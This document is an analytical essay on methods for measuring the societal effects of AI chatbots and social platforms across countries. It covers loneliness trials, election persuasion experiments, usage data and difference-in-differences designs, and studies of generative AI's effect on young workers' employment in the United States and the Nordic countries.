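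Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group (p = 0.028). People who gave it up also reported more in-person contact and more social support. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for the recipes and ideas they would normally have got from a chatbot. Their emotional state and working hours did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial ended, the loneliness gap was 0.16 standard deviations.

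Zhao and colleagues expected their trial to reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 or larger, and trials that detect much smaller effects than planned tend to overestimate them. Dropout is a bigger concern. At the end of the two weeks, 86% of the treatment group answered the survey but only 74% of the control group did, perhaps because the treatment group had an $80 bonus at stake and the control group less than $6. If the people who left the control group were becoming less lonely, their absence would make abstention look better than it was. Adjusting for the characteristics of those who left gave similar estimates, but it could not account for differences the researchers did not measure.

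The effect was larger for people who had held an account longer, but it did not vary with the time they spent on AI each day. This is hard to reconcile with the basic equation, in which the effect grows in proportion to exposure. Habits may matter more than time spent, or people may report their time inaccurately.

An alternative is to assign people to use a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 981 people to different types of conversation for four weeks and tracked their loneliness and problematic use. Zhao and colleagues point out that introducing people to AI reveals effects only on new users, and that people who have never used it are becoming scarce.

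The loneliness trial took place in one country, so it provides no estimate of τ and no prediction interval for countries such as Japan or Brazil. If chatbots increase loneliness by replacing small requests to other people, the effect may well depend on how often people in a country make such requests.

### Persuasion in three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues, reports chatbot persuasion experiments run before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters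 by about 10 points.

Because the researchers randomized within each country, a swing in national opinion cannot explain the difference. Americans may have had firmer views of Trump and Harris than Canadians and Poles had of their candidates, but three elections are too few to test that.

These experiments measure what a chatbot can do when researchers instruct it to persuade people who are paid to listen. The effect on an election also depends on how many voters have such a conversation. If 2% of voters had one and each moved by 10 points, the average across all voters would move by 0.2 points.

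### What one person's abstention misses

All the deactivation trials share a limit, which a small extension of the equation makes clear. Let person i's hostility depend on their own use of a platform and on everyone else's:

hostility(i) = k + a × own use(i) + g × use by others

Here k is the person's hostility if nobody used the platform. When a few hundred people leave, the rest of the country keeps using it, so use by others is the same for leavers and stayers and cancels out, as national causes do. The trial therefore estimates a, the effect of a person's own use. Removing the platform from the whole country would also remove the effect of use by others, g, and so change hostility by a + g.

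Suppose that a is 0.03 and g is 0.20. A perfect trial would find an effect of 0.03, and newspapers would report that the platform barely matters, although removing it from the whole society would reduce hostility by 0.23. The two parts can also have opposite signs. A teenager who quits the app by herself may be miserable because her friends are all still on it, but she might be happier if everyone quit at once.

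A null result therefore does not rule out harm from the system. If politicians write angrier speeches because anger spreads online, someone who has left Facebook still hears them on television. Allcott and colleagues list this among their study's limits, since removing many users could change how people get information and what news outlets cover. The Twitter holdout has the same problem, because people in it followed accounts whose owners were writing for the ranked timeline.

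Like Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT, these trials are also too short to show a harm that builds up over years.

Arceneaux and colleagues suggest having groups of friends leave the platform together. Researchers could go further and randomize in two stages. They would first choose which towns get a large share of leavers, say half of all users, and which get almost none. Then they would choose the leavers within each town. Comparing people who stayed in the two kinds of town gives an estimate of g, since only their neighbours' use differs.

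Such a trial would need dozens of towns and a lot of money. It still could not measure the effects of anything that reaches every town at once, such as a party leader's speeches or the evening news. To study those effects, an evaluator has to go back to comparing countries.

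## When a system is released everywhere at once: using differences in use

OpenAI released ChatGPT in most of the world on the same day, 30 November 2022. Change.org's late launch in Australia gave researchers a comparison country for eleven weeks, but ChatGPT's release left them almost none. Countries where OpenAI offered no service, such as China and Russia, are poor comparisons for France or Brazil.

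Use still differs between countries. In early 2026, about 70% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, compared with 31% in the United States. An evaluator can therefore ask whether a harm grew faster where people use chatbots more. The answer depends on how well anyone can measure use, and on why some countries use AI more than others.

### Counting users

Researchers can survey people about their AI use, but surveys often cover a single country, and people may misreport their own use (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025, *Who is using AI to code?*). Web traffic data cover the whole world but miss use inside apps. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites an estimate from web traffic that low-income countries made less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024.

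AI companies have the most detailed data on use. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product in a given period. It takes anonymous records of activity on its own platforms and scales them up to account for each country's devices, internet access and population.

| Share of working-age people using generative AI | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
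|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The first two columns come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the third from news reports of the next edition. Those reports give different figures for the Emirates. RYT9's Thai report, *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI…* (2026), gives 73.3%. IT之家's Chinese report, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives 70.1%, which is probably a mistake because it is the previous quarter's figure.

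Some of the country figures are regional averages. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft uses these averages for countries where it has too little data, so several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. Coverage is also thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

Anthropic divides each country's share of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, by the country's share of working-age people, so a score of 1 means that use is proportional to population. In September 2025, Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6, Canada at 2.9, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Australia ranked first, with more than six times the use expected from its population.

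Microsoft had ranked Australia eleventh in the first quarter, at 39.5%, or 2.2 times the world average. The two figures can both be right, because Anthropic counts how much one product is used, while Microsoft counts people who used any AI product. Someone who asked a chatbot one question in three months counts as much in Microsoft's data as someone who works with one all day. An evaluator has to decide which kind of exposure matters for the harm being studied. For loneliness it is probably hours of conversation, and for scams it may not be local use at all.

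### Why some countries use AI more

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation across 147 economies between national income and the share of people who use AI. Schooling and infrastructure matter too. By Microsoft's figures, 90% of people in the Global North have internet access and 70% have basic digital skills, compared with 66% and 48% in the Global South. But income is far from the whole explanation, since the United States ranks only 21st in the share of people who use AI.

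Language also causes differences in use, because chatbots learn from text and most languages have little of it online. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) sorts countries by how much web text exists in their dominant language. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries where that language has very little web text, compared with 21.3% in the others. This is the source of the often-repeated finding that countries whose languages are well covered in training data adopted generative AI at about twice the rate of the rest.

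Most of that 11.4-point gap is not due to language. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age leaves 2.1 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.8). Three other methods gave estimates between 1.7 and 2.3 points, and the intervals for two of them just include zero. After weighting, the comparison group carried only as much information as about 21 countries. The sorting of countries by language is also rough. It puts Côte d'Ivoire among the countries with a poorly covered language and Cameroon among those with a well-covered one, although French is an official language in both.

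In some kinds of work, a language barrier increases AI use. Scientists everywhere publish mainly in English, so those who find it hard to write in English have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists…* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) covers more than two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, the estimated share of AI-generated text rose by 10.2 percentage points in papers from China and by 3.5 in papers from the Netherlands, which has the highest English proficiency. Across countries, the increase tended to be larger where English proficiency was lower (rank correlation −0.65).

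Heavy use is therefore a poor substitute for random assignment. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are all in Microsoft's top 25, and no Latin American country is. Young people's life ratings had been falling for years in those four countries and rising in Latin America, so an evaluator who simply compared the two groups might blame chatbots for a decline that began before chatbots existed.

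### Homework in one country, leisure in another

Countries that use an AI system equally can still differ in their exposure to it, because people can use it for different purposes. Daepp and Slaughter sampled 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. An AI model sorted the conversations by purpose. In two thirds of countries, most users mainly used Copilot for schooling.

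The share of use that went to schooling fell as national income rose, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The share for leisure, including hobbies and socializing, rose with income (+0.69), and the share for paid work fell somewhat (−0.38). The sample covers one product and only people who had at least five conversations, and use may have changed since 2024. But the correlations are strong enough that an evaluator shouldn't assume people in Malawi and Norway use an hour with a chatbot for the same things.

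Suppose chatbots harm learning when pupils use them for homework, and people in two countries each spend two hours a week with one. If homework takes up 60% of that time in the first country and 20% in the second, the relevant exposure is 1.2 hours a week in the first and 0.4 in the second. An evaluator who compared only total hours would see no difference in exposure and might attribute the extra harm in the first country to national context.

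Country rankings change with the activity, too. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that at the end of 2024, AI wrote 30% of new Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the United States, 24% in Germany, 23% in France, 22% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. China had the lowest share of the six, although its scientists were adopting AI-assisted writing quickly. The code came from GitHub, so the estimate may understate Chinese use because many programmers in China also use a domestic rival.

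### From yes-or-no exposure to a dose

Difference-in-differences can still work when every country has the system, if researchers treat use as a dose and ask how much more the outcome changed for each extra unit. Use was zero before the release, so for country c the equation is:

change in Y(c) = change in T + b × D(c) + change in N(c) + error

D(c) is use after the release. As before, T is the common time change and N is the national causes. The evaluator plots each country's change against its use, and the slope of the line through the points is the estimate of b.

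In an invented example, 10% of people use a chatbot in one country and 40% in another. Without the chatbot, an index of some harm would have risen by 2 points in both, so parallel trends hold exactly. The estimated effect is the difference between the index's observed changes in the two countries, divided by the 30-percentage-point difference in use.

| True effect per point of use, light-use country | True effect per point of use, heavy-use country | Change, light-use country | Change, heavy-use country | Estimated effect per point |
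|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0.07 |

The estimate is right when the effect is the same in both countries. If the effects differ, the slope can be larger or smaller than both true effects.

The slope is correct only under an assumption that Callaway, Sant'Anna and Andrew Goodman-Bacon call strong parallel trends. It requires that the two countries would have changed equally if neither had used the system, and also if both had used it the same amount. The light-use country then shows what 10% use would have done in the heavy-use one. This assumption is doubtful if people adopt a tool most where it helps them most, or if they use it for homework in one country and for leisure in the other.

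An evaluator can test ordinary parallel trends by checking whether countries that now use chatbots heavily were already diverging from the rest before 2022. No such check exists for the stronger assumption, because nobody had received any dose before the release. If one comparable country had not received the chatbot, the evaluator could have subtracted its 2-point rise from the rise in each of the others to get the correct effects, 2 and 8 points in the top row, and would have needed only ordinary parallel trends.

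### When the measure of use is wrong

Random errors in measuring use shrink the estimated effect. If the errors are unrelated to everything else, the estimate is on average the true b multiplied by

λ = variance of true use ÷ (variance of true use + variance of the errors)

Suppose the standard deviation across countries is 12 points for true use and 6 points for the errors. Then λ = 144 ÷ (144 + 36) = 0.8, and a true effect of 0.20 appears as 0.16.

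Adjusting for income makes this worse. If income explains three quarters of the variance in true use, the adjustment leaves only 36 of the 144 but removes none of the error variance, which is also 36. This lowers λ to 0.5 and the estimate to 0.10. An evaluator who sees the estimate drop from 0.16 to 0.10 might conclude that income was a confounder, although in this example it has no effect on the harm.

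An evaluator can estimate λ from two separate measures of use. λ equals the correlation between the two measures if they are equally noisy and their errors are unrelated. Microsoft's and Anthropic's figures can't be used this way, because they measure different things and both companies may have less complete data on poor countries.

Other errors in measuring use can make the estimated slope too steep. A measure that records exactly half of everyone's use doubles the slope. The regional averages that Microsoft's data uses for countries with too little data can have a similar effect. Those countries are probably poorer than their neighbours, so the averages are likely to overstate their use and make the range of use look narrower than it is.

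Daniotti and colleagues faced this problem when estimating how AI affects programmers' output. They trained a classifier to recognize AI-written code, using human-written functions, mostly from 2018, and AI-written twins. To make each twin, one model described the function in English and a second wrote new code from the description. They compared each programmer's output at different levels of AI use, with a constant for each programmer and each quarter. Moving from no AI to the American level of 30% raised code contributions by 2.4%.

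The researchers cite three studies of access to AI coding tools, which found an average increase of 8.2%. Measurement error alone could conceivably explain the difference between this figure and their own estimate if λ were about 0.3. If someone uses AI for 30% of their functions and publishes ten in a quarter, their measured share will vary by about 14 percentage points by chance. The researchers' checks also suggest that error lowers their estimate. But the three studies measured access rather than use, and in different groups of programmers, so the estimates need not match.

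Confounding could push the estimate in the other direction. A programmer who starts an exciting project may write more code and use more AI that quarter, and neither constant removes this bias. A placebo test using the years before AI coding tools found no link between the classifier's false alarms and output, but it cannot detect a confounder that appeared along with the tools. Daniotti and colleagues say their design is not optimized for estimating causal effects.

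Even at face value, the estimate implies little divergence between countries. If the effect is the same in the United States and China, the 18-point difference in AI use between them would lead to about 1.5% more contributions in the country that uses AI more.

### What heavy and light users share

Comparing countries by use recovers only the part of the effect that grows with local use. Suppose the chatbot in the top row of the invented example also adds 5 points of harm in every country regardless of local use, for instance because fraudsters anywhere can use it to write convincing messages to victims in any country. The changes are now 9 and 15 points, but the slope is still 6 ÷ 30, or 0.2. The evaluator would report effects of 2 and 8 points, when the true effects are 7 and 13.

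Extending the line back to zero use gives a rise of 7 points, which is the sum of the 2 that would have happened anyway and the 5 from the chatbot, and the data can't separate them. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. In the study of programmers, the constant for each quarter removes any gain that all programmers shared, such as the gain from better free software that others had written with AI.

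The study of scientific writing is a rare case in which the shared part of the change is visible. Liu and colleagues' estimate of the share of AI-generated sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. The starting values are nearly all false alarms, since few scientists used such tools before ChatGPT. Subtracting them gives increases of 15.5 and 11.4 points, which differ by 4.1 points, while the final levels differ by only 2.2. The study's own difference-in-differences estimate, which adjusts for other characteristics of the papers and averages over the two years after the release, is 2 points.

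An evaluator worried that AI makes scientific prose more uniform would learn little from those 2 points. Both groups rose by more than 11, and little could have caused that except scientists using chatbots or picking up chatbot phrases from each other's writing. Polarization and loneliness have many other causes, so a rise shared by all countries can't be attributed to AI in the same way.

A relative effect can also exist when the total effect is zero. Suppose journals have room for 100 papers and two groups of scientists publish 50 each. One group starts using AI, writes faster and gets 60 accepted, which leaves 40 for the other. Difference-in-differences gives a gain of 20 papers, twice the AI group's real gain of 10, even though the total is still 100. Liu and colleagues found that scientists whose papers contained more AI text after ChatGPT's release tended to publish slightly more, and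 this kind of displacement could explain part of that link.

### Looking for chance in language and outages

Since AI use does not vary randomly between countries, researchers look for something that changes use and has no other connection to the harm. The study of protest used Facebook's new language versions in this way, and AI models also improve one language at a time. According to Microsoft, ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean, and the share of people there who use AI rose by almost five percentage points in the second half of 2025.

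How well models cover a language is a poor source of chance variation, because the languages with the most text online tend to belong to rich, well-connected countries. A sudden improvement in one language is better, but companies may put the most work into languages with many potential customers, and other things change at the same time. The Decoder reports that Microsoft also credited South Korea's rise in AI use to government policy, including the AI Basic Act and a national strategy committee. A better model may also be more persuasive or more pleasant to talk to, so it changes the effect of each hour of use as well as the number of hours.

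The resulting change in use may be too small to have a detectable effect. If each one-point rise in use added 0.2 points of affective polarization, a five-point rise would add 1 point. Comparing the change in two countries takes four surveys, and with 1,000 partisans in each survey, the sampling error of the comparison would be between one and two points. Misra and colleagues also found no clear change between 2024 and 2025 in the gap in use between countries with poorly covered languages and the rest.

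Comparing language groups within one country would rule out national policy as an explanation, as it did for Facebook. But many people switch languages. Daepp and Slaughter found English heavily overrepresented in conversations from Asian and African countries, especially where models handled the local languages badly. Poor coverage of a language may keep out people who speak no English but barely affect use by those who do.

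Service outages are closer to random. They usually hit every country at once, but at different local times. If a chatbot fails from 9 a.m. to noon in New York, it is mid-afternoon in Paris and close to midnight in Tokyo, so the outage removes far more use in France than in Japan. Anthropic's *Cadences* (2026) used continuous samples of conversations to show that Claude use follows the working week. With similar hourly data for each country, a researcher could calculate how much use an outage removed and compare, for example, how much code programmers in France and Japan published that day.

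Heavy demand can cause outages, so they are not perfectly random. Users can also switch to a rival chatbot within minutes. And because outages last only hours, they are even less useful than Italy's four-week ban for detecting a harm that takes years to develop. Researchers studying slow changes in employment have instead compared occupations within each country by how much of the work a chatbot could do.

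## Generative AI and young workers: several countries, different findings

Economists in at least five countries have compared occupations in this way to test whether generative AI is making it harder for people in their early twenties to get work. Their estimates range from a large fall in young people's employment in the United States to a smaller one in Sweden and none in Finland. These countries got ChatGPT at the same time and the studies used similar designs, so an evaluator can ask whether the results disagree because of differences between the countries or between the studies' methods.

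### Scoring occupations

Exposure has so far meant access to a system or use of it. An occupational exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work an AI model could speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. The most common score comes from Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, who published it in *Science* in 2024. They started from O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks of each occupation, and sorted the tasks into three classes:

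- E1: a chatbot alone could at least halve the time the task takes, at the same quality.
- E2: the model could do so only with extra software built around it.
- E0: neither would halve the time.

The score is the share of tasks in E1 plus half the share in E2. An occupation with ten tasks, three in E1 and four in E2, scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. In the Norwegian data that Hernæs and Kostøl (2026) used in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, building caretakers score 0, nurses 0.34, general office clerks 0.60 and one group of software developers 0.77. Researchers usually divide the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

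The ratings reflect what models could do in early 2023. Anthropic's index measures how often people ask Claude for help with an occupation's tasks. It separates cases where people hand over the whole task (automation) from cases where they work with the model (augmentation). A Swedish index starts from AI systems' benchmark results.

### The shared comparison

The basic design compares young with older workers, in exposed and less exposed jobs, before and after ChatGPT's release. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, did this with American government records, which classify jobs by industry. They measured the change in the logarithm of employment from the year before ChatGPT to the end of 2025, in the 21 states with complete records:

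| | Exposed industries | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24 | −0.143 | +0.082 | −0.225 |
| Aged 35–44 | +0.023 | +0.070 | −0.047 |
| Young minus older | | | −0.178 |

The last figure means that young people's employment in exposed industries fell, relative to other industries, by about 16% more than older people's did. Like other comparisons between age groups, it leaves out any effect of AI that both age groups share, and it measures a causal effect only if the parallel trends assumption holds.

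Several teams also make the comparison within employers, following a study from Stanford University. For each age group, they fit:

log of expected employment(f,q,t) = A(f,q) + B(f,t) + g(q,t)

Here f is the employer, q the exposure group and t the month. A is the employer's usual staffing in that group, and B captures anything that affects all of the employer's groups in that month, such as a company-wide hiring freeze. The estimate, g, is the change in employment in group q since October 2022, relative to the least exposed group. This design can't control for a shock that hits only junior office jobs, and it leaves out young people who find work at new firms.

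### United States

The Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) started the debate. It uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

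The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, with no rise in dismissals or departures. It is largest in occupations where Claude users hand over whole tasks, which is called automation. An occupation one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10% lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds, while augmentation showed no clear link. The three economists describe these as patterns and do not claim that AI caused them. The 19% is a relative figure, and total employment of this age group in the sample fell by only about 2%.

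Government surveys show a smaller gap. In the American Community Survey, the difference between the most and least exposed groups between 2022 and 2024 is 2.2%, with an interval from −5.5% to +1.1%, compared with 13.2% in the payroll data. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, but differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed jobs. A change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses may explain part of the disagreement.

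Meng and Chen's estimate from a second government survey, the Current Population Survey, was −0.127 when they compared national totals. It shrank to −0.020 and was no longer significant when they weighted every combination of occupation, state and month equally. They also repeated their main calculation for the periods during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, and got −0.168 and −0.193. So young workers can lose this much ground in exposed jobs without generative AI. But in those earlier periods exposed employment also shrank for older workers, which has not happened recently.

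### Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway

The Nordic countries have registers that cover nearly every employee, so researchers there don't have to choose between a payroll company's data and a small survey, as they do in the United States. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to generative AI with the rest within each Swedish employer. By the first half of 2025, employment in the exposed jobs relative to the others had fallen 5.5% for 22- to 25-year-olds and risen 1.3% for people over 50. The gap widened mostly from 2024, so the average since ChatGPT's release is only about 1%.

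*AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) applied the Stanford design to private-sector data up to September 2025. Employment among people in their twenties fell slightly, but about equally in more and less exposed occupations. Within employers, the more exposed groups did, if anything, slightly better. Kauhanen and Rouvinen's earlier study, *Assessing Early Labour Market Effects of Generative AI*, used synthetic difference-in-differences on all wage earners and found no significant change in employment or wages.

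For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations about their chatbot use and linked the answers to official records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, earnings and hours had changed so similarly among users and non-users that the estimates rule out average effects above 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations has also declined in Denmark. But workplaces that encourage chatbot use have not hired or employed fewer early-career workers than other workplaces, so the firms adopting AI do not seem to be driving the decline.

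Two teams have studied Norway. Hernæs and Kostøl found that the most exposed private-sector occupations grew by 0.1% and the least exposed by 0.3% between October 2022 and February 2026, counting workers of all ages. For young workers, they describe the relative decline as an imprecise zero, although some occupations, such as software development, show a fall. Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found small, insignificant negative estimates for young people in data to March 2025. Iacono said in Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) that it was too early to tell, and that there were hints in the data that exposed occupations are becoming harder for young people to enter.

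| Country | Data end | Young group | Compared with | Estimate for the young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, payroll | June 2026 | 22–25 | Less exposed occupations | −19% |
| United States, government records | End of 2025 | 22–24 | Other industries and older workers | −16% |
| Sweden | First half of 2025 | 22–25 | Other occupations at the same employer | −5.5% |
| Finland | September 2025 | 22–25 and 26–30 | Least exposed occupations at the same employer | No fall |
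| Denmark | December 2024 | Early career | Workplaces that do not encourage chatbots | No difference |
| Norway, private sector | February 2026 | 21–30 | Least exposed occupations | Imprecise zero |
| Norway, longer series | March 2025 | Early career | Less exposed occupations at the same employer | Small, insignificant |

### How much do the countries really differ?

The table exaggerates the difference between the United States and Sweden, because the American 19% is a simple comparison of totals and the Swedish 5.5% comes from comparisons within employers. Earlier versions of the Stanford study emphasized within-employer estimates, of 13% and then 16%. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), which summarizes the latest version, reports that these estimates still point in the same direction but now depend more on how the regression is set up.

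The best check is to run the same regression on American and European data. *Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, 2026) does this with online résumés from large firms. By October 2025, junior-level employment in the most exposed group had fallen, relative to the least exposed group at the same firm, by 5.3% in the United States and 4.0% in the European Union. At the entry level, one step below junior, the falls were 3.1% and 3.2%. On this evidence, the American effect within large firms is about the size of the Swedish one.

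The study has two serious weaknesses. It treats the European Union as one place, so it cannot show whether Sweden differs from Finland. Its exposure score, which is based on the tone of news coverage about AI and particular tasks, also depends partly on the outcome. The researchers tried three scores on 30 large American companies and chose this one because it put the falls in junior employment in the neatest order. With Eloundou and colleagues' score, junior employment had fallen 3.9 points more in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. With the news score, the difference was 10.5 points. Journalists may also write more gloomily about AI in jobs that are already disappearing.

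The Norwegian results may not contradict the Swedish one either, because an imprecise estimate near zero can be compatible with a fall of 5.5%. An evaluator who sorts countries into "effect" and "no effect" by statistical significance will overstate the disagreement between them. Finland is harder to reconcile with Sweden, since its estimates for young workers tend to go in the opposite direction.

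### Interest rates, remote work and education

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, first raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lodefalk and colleagues used that gap to separate the two causes in 4.6 million job advertisements. Vacancies began to fall after the rate rise in both exposed and less exposed occupations, and fell about 12% further in the exposed ones. After ChatGPT's release, vacancies in exposed occupations fell about another 6% relative to the rest, which could be chance (p = 0.11). An evaluator who compared only the months before and after November 2022 would have attributed the decline to ChatGPT, though it was already under way. The timing is less clear when exposure is measured with Eloundou and colleagues' score, because more of the fall then comes after ChatGPT's release.

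Interest rates explain the gap in young people's employment less well than they explain vacancies. In Sweden, the employment gap widened two years after the first rate rise. In the United States, it kept growing while rates levelled off and then fell. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates changes the US estimate only from −17.9% to −17.8%, but the adjustment relies on data from before 2020, when rates mainly affected the production of goods, so it may understate their effect on office jobs. Norway's central bank raised its rate from zero to 4.5% between 2021 and 2024, yet no clear gap opened for young Norwegians. Japan would be a good test because rates there stayed near zero through 2023. If young Japanese fell behind in exposed jobs at the same time as young Americans, interest rates could hardly be the reason.

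Remote work is a rival explanation because it affects nearly the same desk jobs as AI and may make firms reluctant to train beginners. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and early-career hiring largely disappears after adjusting for remote work. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, *The Bottom Rung*, objects that they measured remote work firm by firm but AI only by a score for each occupation. When a regression includes two closely related causes, the better-measured one tends to absorb the effect of both. In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work lowers the estimate only from 17.9% to 15.2%. In Sweden, the extra fall in vacancies after ChatGPT's release occurred in occupations that people cannot do from home. Measuring each firm's AI use as accurately as its remote work would allow a fair comparison.

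Education matters more, since adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the American estimate from 18% to 9%. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would make education a confounder. But AI may also be best at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The two figures are therefore best read as a range.

### Trends that began before ChatGPT

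In the payroll data, young people's relative employment in the most exposed occupations rose during the pandemic to about 13 points above its 2018–19 level. It had lost those 13 points by November 2022, and by June 2026 it was about 17 points below the old level. The decline averaged about 5.4 points a year before ChatGPT's release and 4.7 a year after, so it did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that if the decline were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped at the old level. This is a good argument that something new has lowered young people's relative employment since 2022. AI is one candidate, and they name remote work and disrupted schooling as others.

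A more general test is to backdate the event, as the petition study did with its false launch date. Facius and Iacono did this in their synthetic difference-in-differences analysis, and the earlier date gave larger estimates than the true one in most age groups. They conclude that the decline after 2022 at least partly continues older trends.

In Sweden, by contrast, young people's relative employment in exposed jobs was rising before ChatGPT's release, so if that trend had continued, it would have hidden a decline. But statistical tests reject parallel trends for every age group, and the movements before the release are about as large as the average effect since. Lodefalk and colleagues also tried a false release date of July 2022 and found no decline until 2024. This is a weak test because the false date is only four months early, so nearly all the data after it also come from after the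 real release.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to backdate the comparison by several years in every country and check whether the gap has grown faster since 2022 than in any earlier period of equal length. Meng and Chen did something similar for the United States and found that the recent decline was outside the usual range for years without a downturn. The Norwegian data go back to 2015 and the Danish data to 2008, but the Finnish wage register begins only in 2019, so most of its data from before ChatGPT cover the pandemic.

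### Scores, ages and outcomes

Exposure scores can create differences between countries because researchers have to match American occupations to national ones. In Finland, this reduced 923 occupations to 410. Merging occupations makes the score less precise, which pulls estimates towards zero. But this probably does not explain why Sweden and Finland differ. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues report in ProMarket that the Swedish decline barely changed when they reweighted their sample to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations and used the Finnish team's preferred score.

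How much a wide age band matters depends on the country. Hernæs and Kostøl group everyone from 21 to 30. In Sweden this would make little difference, because the fall was 5.5% among those aged 22 to 25 and 4.9% among those aged 26 to 30. In the American payroll data the falls were about 18% and 5%, so combining the two groups would show a much weaker effect than the younger group alone. Finns start their careers later, so an effect there might appear at older ages, but Kauhanen and Rouvinen found no gap among 26- to 30-year-olds either.

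Differences in the outcome measured matter most for Denmark. Its tight limits on effects on earnings and hours apply only to people who had a job when surveyed. They leave out graduates whom nobody hired, while the American and Swedish declines occurred in hiring. The Danish workplace comparison does cover hiring, but it ends in December 2024, just before the period in which the Swedish gap reached 5.5%. Extending it to 2026 would show whether Denmark is different or whether its data end too early to show a similar decline. An easier step is possible for Finland and Norway, where teams could run the code published by Lodefalk and colleagues on their own registers.

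### Hiring rules

Employers who cannot easily dismiss people may respond to a new technology by hiring less. Swedish law generally protects employees with the longest service, and in Swedish jobs exposed to AI, the fall in hiring of young people was about four times as large as the change in departures. A pooled study of job advertisements in 39 countries supports this idea. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), advertisements fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate, and by more where employment protection is stricter. However, central banks in many of these countries raised interest rates in 2022, which could also have reduced advertisements, and the Swedish data show how easily vacancies can mislead on this point.

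The five countries do not fit the pattern. American employers can dismiss people easily and have the largest decline, while Norway has strong protection and no clear decline. A better test would compare permanent jobs within one country with temporary ones, which employers can end without a dismissal. If protection matters, hiring of young people should fall more for permanent jobs.

### Depth of adoption

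The effect may appear only where employers use AI heavily. In surveys for *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that 43% of American workers use generative AI in their jobs, compared with 32% in six European countries. Swedish firms are the most likely in Europe to use AI in producing goods and services. Both facts fit this explanation, but Norway does not, because Microsoft ranks it third in the world for AI use.

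Comparisons within countries also conflict. In the payroll data, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell most in the American states where people use Claude most, by about 19%. Those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms. Bick and colleagues found no clear link between AI adoption and employment across industries in either the United States or Europe, but they counted workers of all ages, which can hide a loss among the youngest.

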